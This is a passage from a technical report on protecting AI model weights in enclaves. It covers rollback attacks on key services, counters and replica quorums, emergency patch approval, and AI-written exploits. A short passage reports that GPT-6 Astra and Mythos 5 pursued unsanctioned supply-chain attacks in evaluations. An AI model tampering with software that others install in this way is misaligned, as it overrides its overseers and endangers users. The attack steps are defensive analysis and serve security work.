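The most thorough redesign would derive the key from the firmware's content. The start-up code would hash the firmware, instead of reading the SVN in its header, and mix that hash into the seed. In the 2021 attack, the researchers' own firmware would then have received a seed that matched no version AMD had certified, even with its SVN set to 255.

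This has much the same disadvantages as an exact list of measurements in a key policy. Every firmware update would change the signing key, even if it fixed no security flaw, and each new key would need its own certificate. Newer firmware couldn't compute an older version's key, so an updated server couldn't fall back on its old key while it waited for the new certificate. AMD also couldn't let several builds with the same SVN share a key. Buhren and Krachenfels say they can't fully judge how practical this would be without knowing AMD's requirements, but they prefer it on security grounds alone.

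Even this design depends on the seed in the fuses staying secret. Someone who has read it out can hash a genuine copy of AMD's newest firmware and compute the same key as an honest server. Shen and Qin therefore offer the design as a defence against only one of their two methods, the one that loads firmware signed with the attacker's own key. AMD would still have to protect the fuses to stop the other.

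## Protecting the record of trusted versions from rollback

The minimum SVN, the list of accepted measurements and the minimum platform versions are all stored on disk. An intruder who controls that disk can undo the withdrawal of release 1.1 by restoring older copies of this data, which is called a state rollback. An engineer can also cause a state rollback by accident when restoring an old backup after a disk failure.

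### The attack on the key service

Pattern Labs and Anthropic read RAND's levels 4 and 5 as effectively requiring the key service to run inside an enclave, so that the key never leaves an enclave. But an enclave protects only data in memory and does not protect data stored on disk.

Some virtual-machine enclaves have no persistent storage and no way to regenerate the same secret after a restart. The operator could keep the key service running permanently and hold its keys in encrypted memory. An intruder then has no old copy of the disk to restore, but a power cut destroys both the keys and the policy.

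Suppose the operator's key service does use a disk, where it stores its policy and the key encryption key in encrypted form. Policy 41 set the minimum SVN to 1, and policy 42 raised it to 2. An intruder who controls the key service's host copied the disk while policy 41 was in force. The attack takes four steps:

1. Stop the key service.
2. Overwrite its disk with the saved copy.
3. Restart the key service, using its newest release. It decrypts the disk, finds nothing wrong and loads policy 41.
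4. Start release 1.1 on a server, let it obtain the data key, and send the malformed message.

Encrypting the policy doesn't help, because the intruder doesn't have to read or alter it. A key service that keeps a hash of the policy in memory could detect a swap while running, but stopping the service erases the hash. Chu, Balasubramanian and colleagues point out in *ROLLBACCINE* (2025) that the restarted program can't distinguish this attack from an ordinary crash.

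### Why a signature doesn't show that a policy is the latest

A signature shows who approved a policy and that nobody has altered it since, but not whether a newer policy has replaced it. The signature on policy 41 remains valid after the operator signs policy 42. Sealed data has the same limitation. *TEE Is Not a Healer* (Keshavarzi, Chockler and Gotsman, 2025) explains that an enclave can check that it wrote the data at some point, but not that the data is the most recent version.

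A sequence number in the signed policy helps only if the key service can check it against the expected number. The service could identify policy 42 as newer than policy 41 if it received both, but the intruder supplies only 41. The key service therefore needs a trustworthy record of the number 42, stored where the intruder can't restore an older version.

The number also has to cover everything the key service stores. Fortanix warns of partial rollback, in which a storage service returns sealed files of different ages. If the operator kept its deny list in a separate file, an intruder could restore an old copy of only that file and leave policy 42 in place. Fortanix suggests a Merkle tree, a tree of hashes whose top hash changes whenever any file does.

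### Hardware counters

A monotonic counter is a number that software can raise but never lower. *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (Burke, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues, 2025) describes how earlier systems use one. The program hashes each piece of its data, combines the hashes into one, and signs the combined hash together with the counter's value. When it reads the data back, it checks the signature and compares the signed value with the counter. In the example, the counter reads 42 and the restored disk contains 41, so the key service refuses to load the policy.

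The first SGX processors came with trusted counters, but Intel TDX and AMD SEV don't have them. Burke and colleagues assume that the operator adds a security chip such as a TPM, a separate hardware security module or a counter service. The host carries messages between the enclave and the added counter, so the enclave should include a nonce in each request and authenticate each reply. Otherwise an intruder could replay an old reply that gives a lower count.

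A crash during an update can also cause trouble because the key service must change both the disk and the counter. If it raises the counter first and then crashes, the disk still contains policy 41 and the service locks itself out. If it writes to the disk first, a crash can leave behind a signed policy 42 that never took effect, which an intruder might use later. Burke and colleagues therefore require that each update happen completely or not at all, and that recovery reject data from unfinished updates.

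A counter in one machine is a problem if the key service has to move to another. *Reinforcing Secure Live Migration through Verifiable State Management* (2025) notes that a hardware counter alone can't prevent rollback if the enclave moves without it.

### A group of five replicas

The operator can instead store the latest policy on several machines, so that an intruder has to roll back more than one. Suppose five replicas of the key service run in enclaves on different hosts. With its settings for five replicas and one failure, a protocol by Keshavarzi and colleagues works roughly like this:

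- **Changing the policy.** The operator sends policy 42 to all five replicas. The change counts as complete once four have stored it.
- **Reading the policy.** Before releasing a key, a replica asks all five for their policy, waits for four answers and takes the one with the highest number. It then makes sure that four replicas have stored that policy before using it, in case an earlier change reached only some of them.

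Suppose replicas A, B, C and D stored policy 42 while E was down. Any four answers include at least three from A to D, so if the intruder rolls back two of these replicas, at least one answer still contains 42. To defeat the protocol, the intruder has to roll back three of them and block the fourth's messages, so that all four remaining answers contain 41. If E had stored policy 42 as well, the intruder would have to roll back four replicas.

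If *w* of *n* replicas must store a change and *q* must answer a read, the two groups share at least *w* + *q* − *n* replicas. The intruder has to roll back all of these shared replicas to hide the change from the read.

| Replicas that must store a change / answer a read | Replicas that can be down | Rollbacks needed if only the required number stored policy 42 | Rollbacks needed if all five did |
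|---|---|---|---|
| 3 / 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 / 4 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 5 / 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Many distributed databases use a simple majority, as in the first row, because the system keeps working with two machines down. A simple majority offers little protection against rollback. If A, B and C stored policy 42, the intruder can roll back C, block A and B, and get the answer 41 from C, D and E. An operator that put an ordinary replicated database inside enclaves could easily overlook this weakness.

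Keshavarzi and colleagues prove that a system needs at least 2*k* + min(*b*, *r*) + 1 replicas to stay both correct and available when up to *k* replicas fail, up to *r* of those by rolling back, and up to *b* healthy replicas restart at some point. Tolerating two failures, one of them a rollback, therefore takes six replicas if any healthy replica may restart. With five, the operator has to choose between surviving a second failure and resisting rollback. For a weight key, resisting rollback seems the better choice, although an intruder who stops two replicas can then block key releases and policy changes.

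These counts are useful only if the replicas are hard to roll back together. If one administrator account can restore all five disks, the intruder needs only that account to roll them all back. The operator should put the replicas under separate administrators and separate backup systems, preferably in different buildings.

Replicas can also keep the policy only in memory. A restarted replica then has no old state to load, but it must get the policy from the others before it answers again. Keshavarzi and colleagues warn that simply copying the newest policy from the replicas that answer is unsafe. In the 3 / 3 arrangement, for instance, A might confirm policy 42, restart before any other replica has stored it, and copy policy 41 from the others. When B and C then confirm policy 42, the change counts as stored on three replicas but is on only two.

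Their own protocol, TEE-Rex, handles such restarts without disks or hardware counters. They prove that it never returns outdated data, however many replicas roll back, although it may stop answering if replicas restart too often. They also found serious bugs in some earlier protocols of this kind, which is a good reason for operators not to design their own. *ROTE* (2017) describes an earlier system in which SGX machines assist each other in a similar way, and claims that an attacker would have to reset every participating machine.

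### An outside service that vouches for freshness

An operator with only one key service can have another organisation record the latest policy number. When the key service starts, it sends a nonce to the outside service, which signs a reply containing the nonce and the recorded number. *CVM-Store* (2026), a storage design for confidential virtual machines, reports that existing freshness services add a delay of 1 to 76 milliseconds per change. That is negligible for a policy that changes a few times a month.

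The outside service also stores a record that someone could roll back. Using such a service makes sense if its administrators and backups are separate from the operator's, so that no single intruder controls both. An intruder can still cause an outage by blocking the connection.

Checking only at startup leaves a gap, because the intruder could start two copies of the key service while policy 41 is current. The operator sends policy 42 to one copy, but the other never restarts and keeps policy 41 in memory. The intruder then directs release 1.1 to the copy that still uses policy 41. According to *CVM-Store*, the trusted party must therefore also verify which virtual machine may receive the storage keys and resume from the stored data. The key service could also check the policy number before every key release, as the five replicas do. Even 76 milliseconds is short compared with the time an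 enclave needs to load terabytes of weights.

### Rollbaccine

Chu and colleagues built Rollbaccine to protect programs that their developers can't easily rewrite. It is a Linux kernel module that sits between the file system and the disk, so the program above it needs no changes. One machine runs the program, and one or more backup machines, also in enclaves, receive copies of everything the program writes to disk.

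Rollbaccine encrypts each block of data, keeps its hash in memory and sends a numbered copy to the backups. Programs already mark the writes that must survive a crash, usually by calling `fsync`. Rollbaccine reports these writes as complete only after the backups confirm receiving them and all earlier writes. It copies other writes in the background, which saves time.

After a restart, the machine gets the hashes from the most up-to-date backup, compares them with its own disk and replaces any block that doesn't match. A restored copy of last month's disk would fail this comparison wherever the data had changed. Rollbaccine also gives the restarted machine a new identity and excludes the old one, to stop an intruder from keeping the supposedly crashed machine running as a second copy.

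The team measured the overhead on Azure machines with AMD SEV-SNP, using one backup:

| Workload | Throughput | Latency |
|---|---|---|
| PostgreSQL database | 15% lower | 19% higher |
| HDFS file system | At most 5% lower | Not a separate result |
| Simulated mail server, with an `fsync` every four operations | 71% lower | 2.7 times the baseline |

A key service writes so little that even the mail server's result would hardly matter. Recovery took almost 18 minutes after the team overwrote 100 MB of a 600 GB disk and restarted the machine running the database. Azure took 655 seconds to bring the machine back, the hashes took 11 seconds to transfer, and checking the disk took about 395 seconds. Most of the checking time depends on the size of the disk, so a key service with a small disk would recover sooner.

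If an intruder attacks every machine at once, Rollbaccine detects the rollback but can't recover, so the attack causes an outage instead of loading old data. Recovery relies on a separate service, the Confidential Consortium Framework, to record which machines belong to the current group. This record is much smaller than the disk Rollbaccine protects, but the operator still has to protect it from rollback. Rollbaccine can also only preserve changes that the program explicitly saves with a call such as `fsync`. If the key service reports that policy 42 is in force before calling `fsync`, an intruder can crash it between the two steps and the change is lost.

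Chu and colleagues also found that production systems had each built their own defence against rollback. Signal's key recovery service modifies Raft, a widely used replication protocol. The Confidential Consortium Framework uses a Merkle tree. Google's Confidential Space, Azure's confidential containers and AWS's Bottlerocket check the disk for modifications. An integrity check works well for a software image that never changes, but the expected hash of a key policy changes with every edit, so the operator again has to protect a record of the latest hash. Ordinary encrypted disks don't solve this, because standard Linux tools store the hashes on the same disk as the data, and an intruder can restore old copies of both together. Azure's disk replication doesn't protect against rollback either.

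Enclave hardware lacks general protection against rollback. *Chimera* (2026), a June paper on replicated systems in enclaves, says that enclaves still don't guarantee that a program resumes in the state it was in before an interruption.

### Keyfort

In the attack on the key service, the intruder can start release 1.1 freely and needs only the key. Keyfort, the toolkit presented in *On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments* (March 2026), prevents an old release from starting. It is designed for cars and small devices with RISC-V processors, whose open design any chipmaker can use.

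On these devices, a small piece of trusted firmware called the security monitor starts every enclave. Keyfort makes the monitor store each program's identifier and latest installed version. Before starting an enclave, the monitor compares the enclave's version with the stored one. It refuses to start the enclave if the version is lower, or if the version is higher and the enclave did not arrive through Keyfort's update procedure.

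The monitor keeps this record in a replay-protected memory block, a section of flash storage that rejects old data. Standard embedded storage chips include one. If the device has no such memory, an attacker can roll back the monitor's record during a restart, so the protection lasts only until the device is switched off. Keyfort can use an outside counter service instead.

If the operator's servers had this mechanism, it would also stop the attack on sealed keys, because version 1.1 could never run to open its old file. But Keyfort couldn't replace the minimum version in the key policy. A device with no entry for a program creates one from whatever version it installs first, so an intruder with a new device could install 1.1. The key service would still have to check the version, which Keyfort includes in the attestation.

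Keyfort also accepts one exact version instead of a minimum. If the operator used release numbers, the monitor would refuse a return from 1.3 to 1.2. If the operator used SVNs, both releases would have the number 2, and the update procedure would refuse to move from 1.2 to 1.3 because it requires a higher number. The operator would need two fields, one for the release and one for its security version.

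Keyfort also provides monotonic counters for an enclave's own data, and these persist across updates because they belong to the program rather than to a single release. Using a counter adds between 0.88% and 1.63% to the time for storing or reading 16 bytes, and less than 0.01% for 1 MB. These figures come from a prototype on one type of development board, and the design assumes that nobody can compromise the security monitor.

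### Restoring the key service after a disaster

Suppose a fire destroys all five replicas, and the only surviving backup contains policy 41. The defences above are designed to refuse that backup. Without an exception, no server can get a key after a restart, but if the exception is too easy to use, an intruder can stop all five replicas and then ask for a restore.

Burke and colleagues object that earlier systems treat every rollback as an attack, although administrators often have good reasons to return to an earlier version. A system can allow this by letting an administrator choose from a stored list of versions. If the list is on an untrusted disk, however, an intruder can substitute an old copy that still includes a vulnerable version the operator has since removed, and the administrator may choose that version.

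The REBOUND system includes the version history and any removals in its current signed state, so a removed version stays removed. To roll back, REBOUND checks that the administrator has permission, restores the old contents under a new counter value, and records who did it and why. Under such a scheme, the operator could undo a bad edit in policy 43 by issuing policy 44 with the contents of policy 42. In tests with a software deployment system, REBOUND added less than a second to simple builds and less than 5% to complex ones.

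REBOUND needs its trusted counter to survive, so it helps more with a bad edit than with a fire. After a fire, people have to supply the missing information. The policy is short enough to rewrite, and rewriting it is safer than restoring policy 41. The operator can take the SVNs from its signed release records, set the minimum to 2, and give the new policy a number far above any it could have used before, such as 1,000. This recovery procedure should require at least as many approvals as an ordinary policy change, because an intruder will use whichever is easier.

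The key encryption key is harder to replace. If it existed only in the five destroyed enclaves, nobody can decrypt the stored weights through the key service again, and an operator that followed Pattern Labs and Anthropic's advice has no unencrypted original. A copy of the key in a safe would allow recovery, but anyone who opened the safe could unwrap the data key without satisfying any policy, and the copy would break RAND's condition that the key stay inside the enclave. The operator can instead keep a copy inside an enclave by placing at least one replica in a distant data centre with its own power supply. Under the 4 / 4 rule, that replica must not be able to release keys alone, so the operator needs to decide in advance who can authorise it to form a new group.

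## Deciding how fast to patch and how much to review

Suppose a researcher reports a flaw in release 1.3, which all of the hypothetical operator's servers now run, and the team writes a fix within a day. If the operator spends two weeks reviewing the fix, attackers have two weeks to use the flaw. If it ships the fix the same night, the security of the weights depends on code that nobody has checked properly, which could contain another flaw or something malicious. Either choice could lead to the theft of the weights, which the operator can't undo.

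Pattern Labs and Anthropic tell operators to install security patches "in a timely manner", and they repeat RAND's requirement that all code in the enclave be audited. They don't say which should take priority when there isn't time for both.

### A rule for comparing the two risks

Let *h* be the chance per day that someone steals the weights through the known flaw, *d* the number of days that a hurried release saves, and *q* the added chance that the hurried release itself leads to a theft. Haste pays if

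*h* × *d* > *q*

The value of the weights doesn't appear, because the loss is the same in both cases.

Suppose a full review takes 12 days and a hurried one takes 2, so *d* is 10. If *h* is 0.5%, then *h* × *d* is 5%, and the operator should hurry unless it thinks the hurried release adds more than a 5% chance of theft. (The exact chance over ten days is 4.9%. The product is a good approximation only while it is small: at 20% a day it would be 200%, when the true figure is 89%.)

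The operator can estimate *d* fairly well. It should count the days until the key service stops releasing keys to version 1.3, not until the last server has the fix. If the team trusts the hurried release less and so rolls it out more slowly, it loses some of the days it saved.

Nobody can measure *h* well, but base rates suggest it is low. Rapid7's *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report key takeaways* (2026) counts 146 newly disclosed flaws of high or critical severity that attackers were confirmed to have exploited in 2025, and puts the exploitation rate at 0.8% of disclosures. If the operator's flaw were typical, 5% in ten days would be a large overestimate. But few flaws give access to anything as valuable as a frontier model's weights. Rapid7 could also count only confirmed cases, and an intruder who copies a key out of an enclave on a host they control may leave no evidence. A reasonable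 person could put *h* anywhere from 0.01% to 5%, which gives a ten-day risk of 0.1% to 40%.

The last input, *q*, is the chance that the hurried release contains a flaw or malicious code that a full review would have caught, multiplied by the chance that someone exploits it before the operator removes it. For an honest mistake, the second factor may be small. If one hurried fix in 20 adds a serious flaw, and there is a 10% chance that an attacker finds and exploits it in time, *q* is 0.5%. For malicious code, the second factor is close to 1, because the person who planted the code already knows where it is. A 1% chance that someone can get malicious code through a hurried review, but not a full one, therefore adds almost 1% to *q*. These figures are invented, and there seem to be no published rates to replace them.

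The rule also treats *h* as constant, but *h* depends heavily on who knows about the flaw. While only the researcher and the team know, *h* might be 0.02% a day, so ten more days of review would add only 0.2 percentage points to the risk. In that case, the operator should review the fix fully and keep it secret. Secrecy isn't possible if the flaw is in a public library and already widely known. Publishing the source code for outside audit before deploying the fix would also reveal the flaw, so auditors should get the code privately first.

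### Stopping the service until the fix is ready

The operator has a third choice, which is to stop serving the model. It removes 1.3 from the key policy and shuts down the enclaves that already hold the key. Nobody can then use the flaw to reach weights in memory, and the reviewers can take their time. With the same figures and a *q* of 1%, the choices compare like this:

| Choice | Days the flaw is open | Chance of theft | Days out of service |
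|---|---|---|---|
| Keep serving during a full review | 12 | About 6% | 0 |
| Keep serving during a hurried review | 2 | About 2% | 0 |
| Stop until a hurried review is finished | 0 | About 1% | 2 |
| Stop until a full review is finished | 0 | Close to 0 | 12 |

The table covers only these two sources of risk and leaves out the time for the rollout.

Stopping the service for the two days of a hurried review lowers the chance of theft by one percentage point. If a day without service costs $5 million, stopping is worthwhile when losing the weights would cost more than $1 billion. Waiting for the full review lowers the chance by about one more point but takes ten more days, so the extra wait is worthwhile only when the loss would cost more than $5 billion.

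The operator can find the cost of an outage in its accounts. The damage from stolen weights is much harder to estimate, because it includes the harm that thieves could do to other people with the model. An operator that weighs lost revenue only against its own losses from a theft will stop the service too rarely.

It may not have to stop completely. It can run a less valuable model on the same servers, as it might while waiting for firmware updates. It can also combine the choices by stopping at once and setting the length of the review a day later, when it knows more about the flaw.

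### How soon attackers exploit a flaw

Attackers now exploit newly disclosed flaws much sooner than they used to. The Zero Day Clock, a website that tracks the time from disclosure to confirmed exploitation, put the average at one week in 2025 and one day in 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Teams Must Shift from Patching to Mitigation in the AI Era*. Its estimate of one minute for 2027 looks like a trend line extended too far. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, gives a mean of minus seven days for 2025, based on investigations by Google's security firm Mandiant. The mean is negative because attackers often exploited a flaw before its patch came out.

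Both patterns appeared in October 2026 with PHP2Shell, a set of flaws in the PHP programming language. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Amazon detected an attempt to exploit the flaws four days before they were published, and that further attempts were first reported within 19 minutes of disclosure.

The median time that organisations took to finish installing patches rose from 32 to 43 days in Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, according to The Costa Rica News' *AI Cuts the Time to Detect and Exploit Digital Vulnerabilities*. The hypothetical operator's cautious 23-day rollout would be faster than that median but still far too slow.

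These averages include only flaws that attackers exploited, so they don't contradict Rapid7's 0.8%. Attackers seem never to exploit most flaws, but they exploit the rest almost immediately. Much of the risk from a published flaw therefore falls in the first day or two, before even a hurried review is finished. This is a good reason to stop the service, or turn off the vulnerable feature, on the first day. It also makes shortening a review from 12 days to 9 less useful than the rule suggests.

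#### What current models can do

Attackers can find the flaw behind a patch by comparing the old code with the new. This used to take experts days or weeks. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, tested how much faster Anthropic's models are. They gave the models 18 security patches for Firefox's JavaScript engine, including the changed source code but not Mozilla's description of each flaw. Claude Mythos Preview, the strongest model in the test, wrote working exploits for eight of the flaws. The first took just under an hour and all eight took about 12 hours.

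Mozilla had published the source code for the first of those fixes 18 days before it released the corrected browser. An operator that publishes the source of release 1.4 before updating its servers would give attackers the same head start.

The second test covered 21 flaws in the Windows kernel, for which the models had only compiled programs. Mythos Preview again built eight exploits, at a total cost of $15,700, and each gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited, and the model triggered 13 of those 14. A vendor's rating is therefore a poor basis for estimating *h*.

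Anthropic was testing its own models, and the tests were easier than a real attack. The Firefox exploits worked on the JavaScript engine alone, and the Windows exploits needed an account on the machine. Xiao and colleagues add that finding targets and avoiding detection also take time. These obstacles are less reassuring for the hypothetical operator because the intruder already controls a server.

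Attackers have started to do the same thing. In November 2026 Google reported that it had found, on an exposed server, a system that compared website software before and after each fix, wrote an attack and used it on sites that hadn't updated. Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook* says the system did this without waiting for human approval. An attacker may not need the patch. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes an open-source developer whose AI agents found a flaw before the patch was public "just by knowing roughly what it was about". If that is common, an operator can't rely on keeping a flaw secret once people outside the team have heard of it.

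Newer models can also find flaws that nobody knew about. OpenAI classes its GPT-6 Astra model as "Critical" for cybersecurity, a level that covers models able to build exploits for unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that Astra got a perfect score on a benchmark of exploits for known flaws. In a separate test on recently disclosed flaws, it found and exploited two previously unknown ones.

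Independent tests by AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, also show rapid progress. AISI found that the length of cyber tasks that models can complete on their own has been doubling every few months, and that recent models exceeded this trend. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of AISI's expert-level tasks and Mythos Preview passed 68.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The Decoder reports that AISI attributes these skills to general progress in reasoning and coding, so other developers' models will probably acquire them too.

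Developers restrict access to their strongest models partly for this reason, but that probably delays attackers by months rather than years. AISI found that two recent open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. None of these tests involved attacking an enclave, so the results support a higher *h* but don't give a number for it.

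### Flaws in inference software

The operator's enclave may contain far more than the operator's own code. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that a flaw in any software inside the enclave, including the Linux kernel and libraries such as PyTorch, endangers it. Recent flaws in widely used inference software vary greatly in how urgently they would need patching to protect a weight key.

| Flaw | What the attacker has to do | Would it be inside the enclave? | Direct threat to the weights? |
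|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, video input (February 2026) | Send a prompt with a malicious video link | Yes, if the enclave runs vLLM | Yes |
| vLLM, model loading (several in 2026) | Get the server to load altered model files | Yes, if the enclave runs vLLM | Only if the attacker can alter the files |
| Triton, authentication bypass (May 2026) | Reach the server over the network | Yes, if the enclave runs Triton | Yes |
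| Triton, crash (February 2026) | Reach the server over the network | Yes, if the enclave runs Triton | No |
| NVIDIA Container Toolkit (2025) | Run a malicious container | Usually not | Not by itself |

The first is the most worrying. It affected vLLM, an open-source program that runs language models. NVD's *CVE-2026-22778*, the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, explains that an invalid image made vLLM return an error message containing a memory address. Programs randomise these addresses to make attacks harder, and the leak reduced the guesses an attacker needed from 4 billion to about 8. A second flaw, in an image decoder, then let the attacker run code on the server. Inside an enclave, that code could read the weights. GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026) notes that the attack was possible even on servers that required an API key.

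Orca Security wrote at the time that nobody had publicly confirmed an attack, although a detailed technical explanation was available. An operator estimating *h* that day would have had little other evidence, but could have turned off video input while reviewing the fix. To protect the weights from an intruder on the host, the enclave itself has to reject video, since the intruder can bypass a filter outside it. This may require a new measurement, but reviewing a change that only disables a feature should take hours rather than days.

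The model-loading flaws let code hidden in a model's files run on the server. Corgea's *vLLM affected by RCE via auto_map dynamic module loading during model initialization* describes one in which the code runs when vLLM starts. The operator serves only its own model, but the host supplies the files. Every file, including the small configuration files stored beside the weights, therefore needs encryption that detects changes.

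These flaws also show that a quick patch may not be enough. vLLM 0.14.1 fixed the video flaw, but Rapid7's *CVE-2026-4944* reports that this version still allowed code from model files to run in two places, because the fix for two earlier flaws was incomplete. NVD's *CVE-2026-27893* appears to describe the same problem and lists 0.18.0 as the corrected version. NVD's *CVE-2026-41523* (2026) describes another flaw of this type, known by June 2026 and fixed in 0.22.0. If a fix has an 80% chance of closing the hole, the operator should multiply *h* × *d* by 0.8 before comparing it with *q*.

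CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-24207* (2026) gives an authentication bypass in Triton, NVIDIA's program for serving models, a severity of 9.8 out of 10 and says an attacker might use it to run code. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-47481* (2026) scores a second bypass, which NVIDIA disclosed in July, at 6.5. The February flaw described in Zero Day Initiative's *NVIDIA Triton Inference Server EVBufferToJson Uncaught Exception Denial-of-Service Vulnerability* (2026) only lets an attacker crash the server. Its *h* for the weights is close to zero, so the fix can wait for a full review unless the crashes become a problem.

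The NVIDIA Container Toolkit lets containers use GPUs. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* describes how a malicious container could use a flaw in the toolkit to take full control of the host. The flaw has a severity score of 9.0, but enclaves are designed on the assumption that an attacker already controls the host, so the operator can patch a toolkit running on the host without changing the enclave. Patching becomes urgent for protecting the weights if the toolkit runs inside a virtual machine that is itself the enclave and an attacker can run their own container there.

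### What review costs and finds

WhatsApp's Private Processing, which runs AI models on users' messages inside enclaves, has had two published security reviews. According to CyberInsider, NCC Group spent 115 person-days on one and reported 21 findings, of which Meta fixed 16. The other, Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025), took 12 weeks of effort and reported 28 issues, 8 of them high severity.

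Five reviewers would need 23 working days, or about a month, to do 115 person-days of work. If *h* is 0.5%, leaving a known flaw open that long carries a risk of about 15%. No operator could put every patch through a review of this size. But both firms were examining an entire system, and a fix of a few lines to a fully reviewed release should need only a small fraction of the time. It seems sensible to schedule thorough reviews of whole releases in advance, and to keep urgent fixes small enough for reviewers to check only the differences.

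Even two detailed reviews don't provide a value for *q*. The operator would have to know which findings a two-day review would have missed, and how many of those would have led to a theft. The reports also don't show how many flaws both firms missed.

AI may shorten reviews considerably. SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Turns N-Days Into N-Hours With Rapid Exploit Creation* reports that Anthropic used Mythos Preview to find 271 flaws in Firefox. TechRadar's *Navigating the 'new normal'*, an opinion piece by the head of a security company, says that about 50 organisations working with the model reported more than 10,000 high or critical flaws in roughly a month. The Costa Rica News reports that one researcher used AI to find the PHP2Shell flaws in a week, after they had gone unnoticed for more than ten years.

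These counts cover flaws the models found in old code, with no figures for what they missed, and some of the severity ratings are estimates. *q* depends on how often a model notices that a new fix has introduced a flaw, or that someone has hidden malicious code in it, and none of the counts measures that. If a model could do most of a 12-day review in one day, *d* would be so small that the operator would rarely have to choose. Until then, the operator will probably have to choose more often, because every serious flaw the same tools find in the enclave's software needs a fix.

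An AI reviewer shouldn't be able to sign or approve releases. An agent with access to the build server would be well placed to carry out a supply-chain attack on the enclave, which means tampering with software that others will install. AISI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. In October it examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued such an attack during AISI's own tests.

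### A small loader and separately approved layers

The operator can avoid some of these decisions by putting less software in the enclave. Pattern Labs and Anthropic write that a well-designed loader can work with many models and "might not require frequent changes". They recommend building it from an empty base image, adding only the libraries it needs and auditing those. A loader with fewer libraries needs fewer urgent fixes and is quicker to review.

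But their enclave program also runs the model, so it has to include an inference engine. If that engine were vLLM, the enclave would hardly be small or stable. Anthropic's design uses a separate loader, which avoids this, but the operator then has to control the accelerator programs, which can also read the weights.

A loader that rarely changes also gives the team little practice at releasing updates. An operator that ships one release a year may discover during an emergency that its build is no longer reproducible, or that two approvers have left. It should rehearse an urgent release every few months with the less valuable model.

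A larger system can have separate approval rules for each layer, depending on what that layer can read:

| Layer | What it can read | Approval of an update |
|---|---|---|
| Loader and key service client | The data key and the weights | Full review |
| Inference engine | The weights | Full review |
| Image and video decoders, in their own enclave | Users' files | One reviewer, same day |
| Network programs on the host | Encrypted traffic | Ordinary software process |

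With this arrangement, the image decoder flaw in vLLM would have given an attacker access to other users' files but not to the weights. The operator could have shipped the fix the same day, because a mistake in it would not have exposed the weights.

The separation works only if the decoder's enclave cannot access the data key and the engine treats everything it receives from the decoder as hostile. Even then, the engine's code for reading the decoded images could have flaws. More layers also mean more combinations to test. If the policy accepts two versions of each of three enclave layers during an update, eight combinations are possible, and the team will probably test only two or three. The inference engine remains the hardest case because it changes often and has to read the weights.

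### Emergency approvals

For a flaw in the loader or the engine, the operator could allow an emergency approval that lasts seven days. A few people check the fix, the key service accepts it, and a full review follows while the fix is running. If the reviewers find a problem or don't finish in time, the approval expires.

An approval that expires after seven days works reasonably well against honest mistakes, because an attacker has only that long to find a flaw nobody knows about, and the reviewers are looking for it at the same time. It does much less against malicious code, which can copy out the data key within a minute of receiving it, long before the approval expires.

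The greatest weakness is that an attacker can cause the emergency. Suppose an intruder has taken over a developer's account but can't get malicious code through a full review. They find a real flaw in the enclave's software and publish it on a Friday night. The team rushes out a fix, the intruder uses the developer's account to add a few malicious lines to it, and two tired approvers approve it. Finding the flaw may be the cheapest step, since models can find flaws and write exploits for a few thousand dollars.

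This changes how the operator should estimate *q*. Suppose there is a 2% chance that an intruder controls a developer's account at any given time and could get code through a hurried review. If emergencies happened at random, most such intruders would never encounter one. But an intruder who can start an emergency doesn't have to wait for one, so operators with an easy emergency route will have more emergencies, and intruders will cause more of them. In a given emergency, *q* may therefore be well above 2%.

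Several restrictions make the route harder to abuse:

- **Reproduce the flaw first.** The team shouldn't use the emergency route for a flaw that nobody can trigger. This needn't cause much delay, since Mythos Preview took about 12 minutes to trigger its first Firefox flaw from the patch. It stops false alarms, but not an attacker who reveals a real flaw.
- **Allow only the fix.** The emergency release should be the last fully reviewed release plus the smallest possible change, and two people should build it separately. The intruder then has to hide malicious code in perhaps 20 lines instead of 2,000.
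- **Keep the number of approvals the same.** As with disaster recovery, the emergency route shouldn't be the easier one. The operator can save time by having reviewers on call at night and at weekends.
- **Make it easier to stop than to approve.** One person on call could be allowed to withdraw a release and shut down its enclaves, while a new release still needs several people. An intruder who takes over that person's account can cause an outage but can't get the weight key.

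The operator should also limit how often it uses the emergency route. If a second emergency follows within a month, it could stop the service and do a full review instead. An attacker who knows about this limit can force an outage by revealing two flaws, but the operator can recover from it.

### A first release to a few servers

Installing a hurried release on a few servers first, as the operator does in ordinary rollouts, limits the damage from crashes but does little to prevent theft of the weights. Every server in the fleet receives the same data key, so malicious code on one server can steal as much as malicious code on all 1,000.

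The trial is safer if the first 10 servers run the less valuable model, which has its own key. The operator can then check that the enclave starts, gets a key and sends nothing unexpected. But malicious code could wait until it receives the frontier model's key before acting, and traffic checks may miss a key of a few dozen bytes hidden in an ordinary response. The trial can catch careless attacks and honest mistakes, but the code still needs to be reviewed.

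A long trial also gives attackers time. An intruder on one of the first 10 servers can copy the new image, compare it with 1.3 and work out what the fix changed while the other 990 servers still run the flawed release. Xiao and colleagues argue that rollouts lasting several weeks rely on the outdated assumption that experts need weeks to make this comparison. The one-hour trial in the operator's urgent rollout therefore seems more sensible for an urgent fix than the two-day trial in its cautious rollout.

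## Testing whether a deployment refuses old versions

A key service can fail to enforce part of a correctly written key policy. To find such a fault, someone has to run an old version of the enclave, request the key, and see whether the service refuses.

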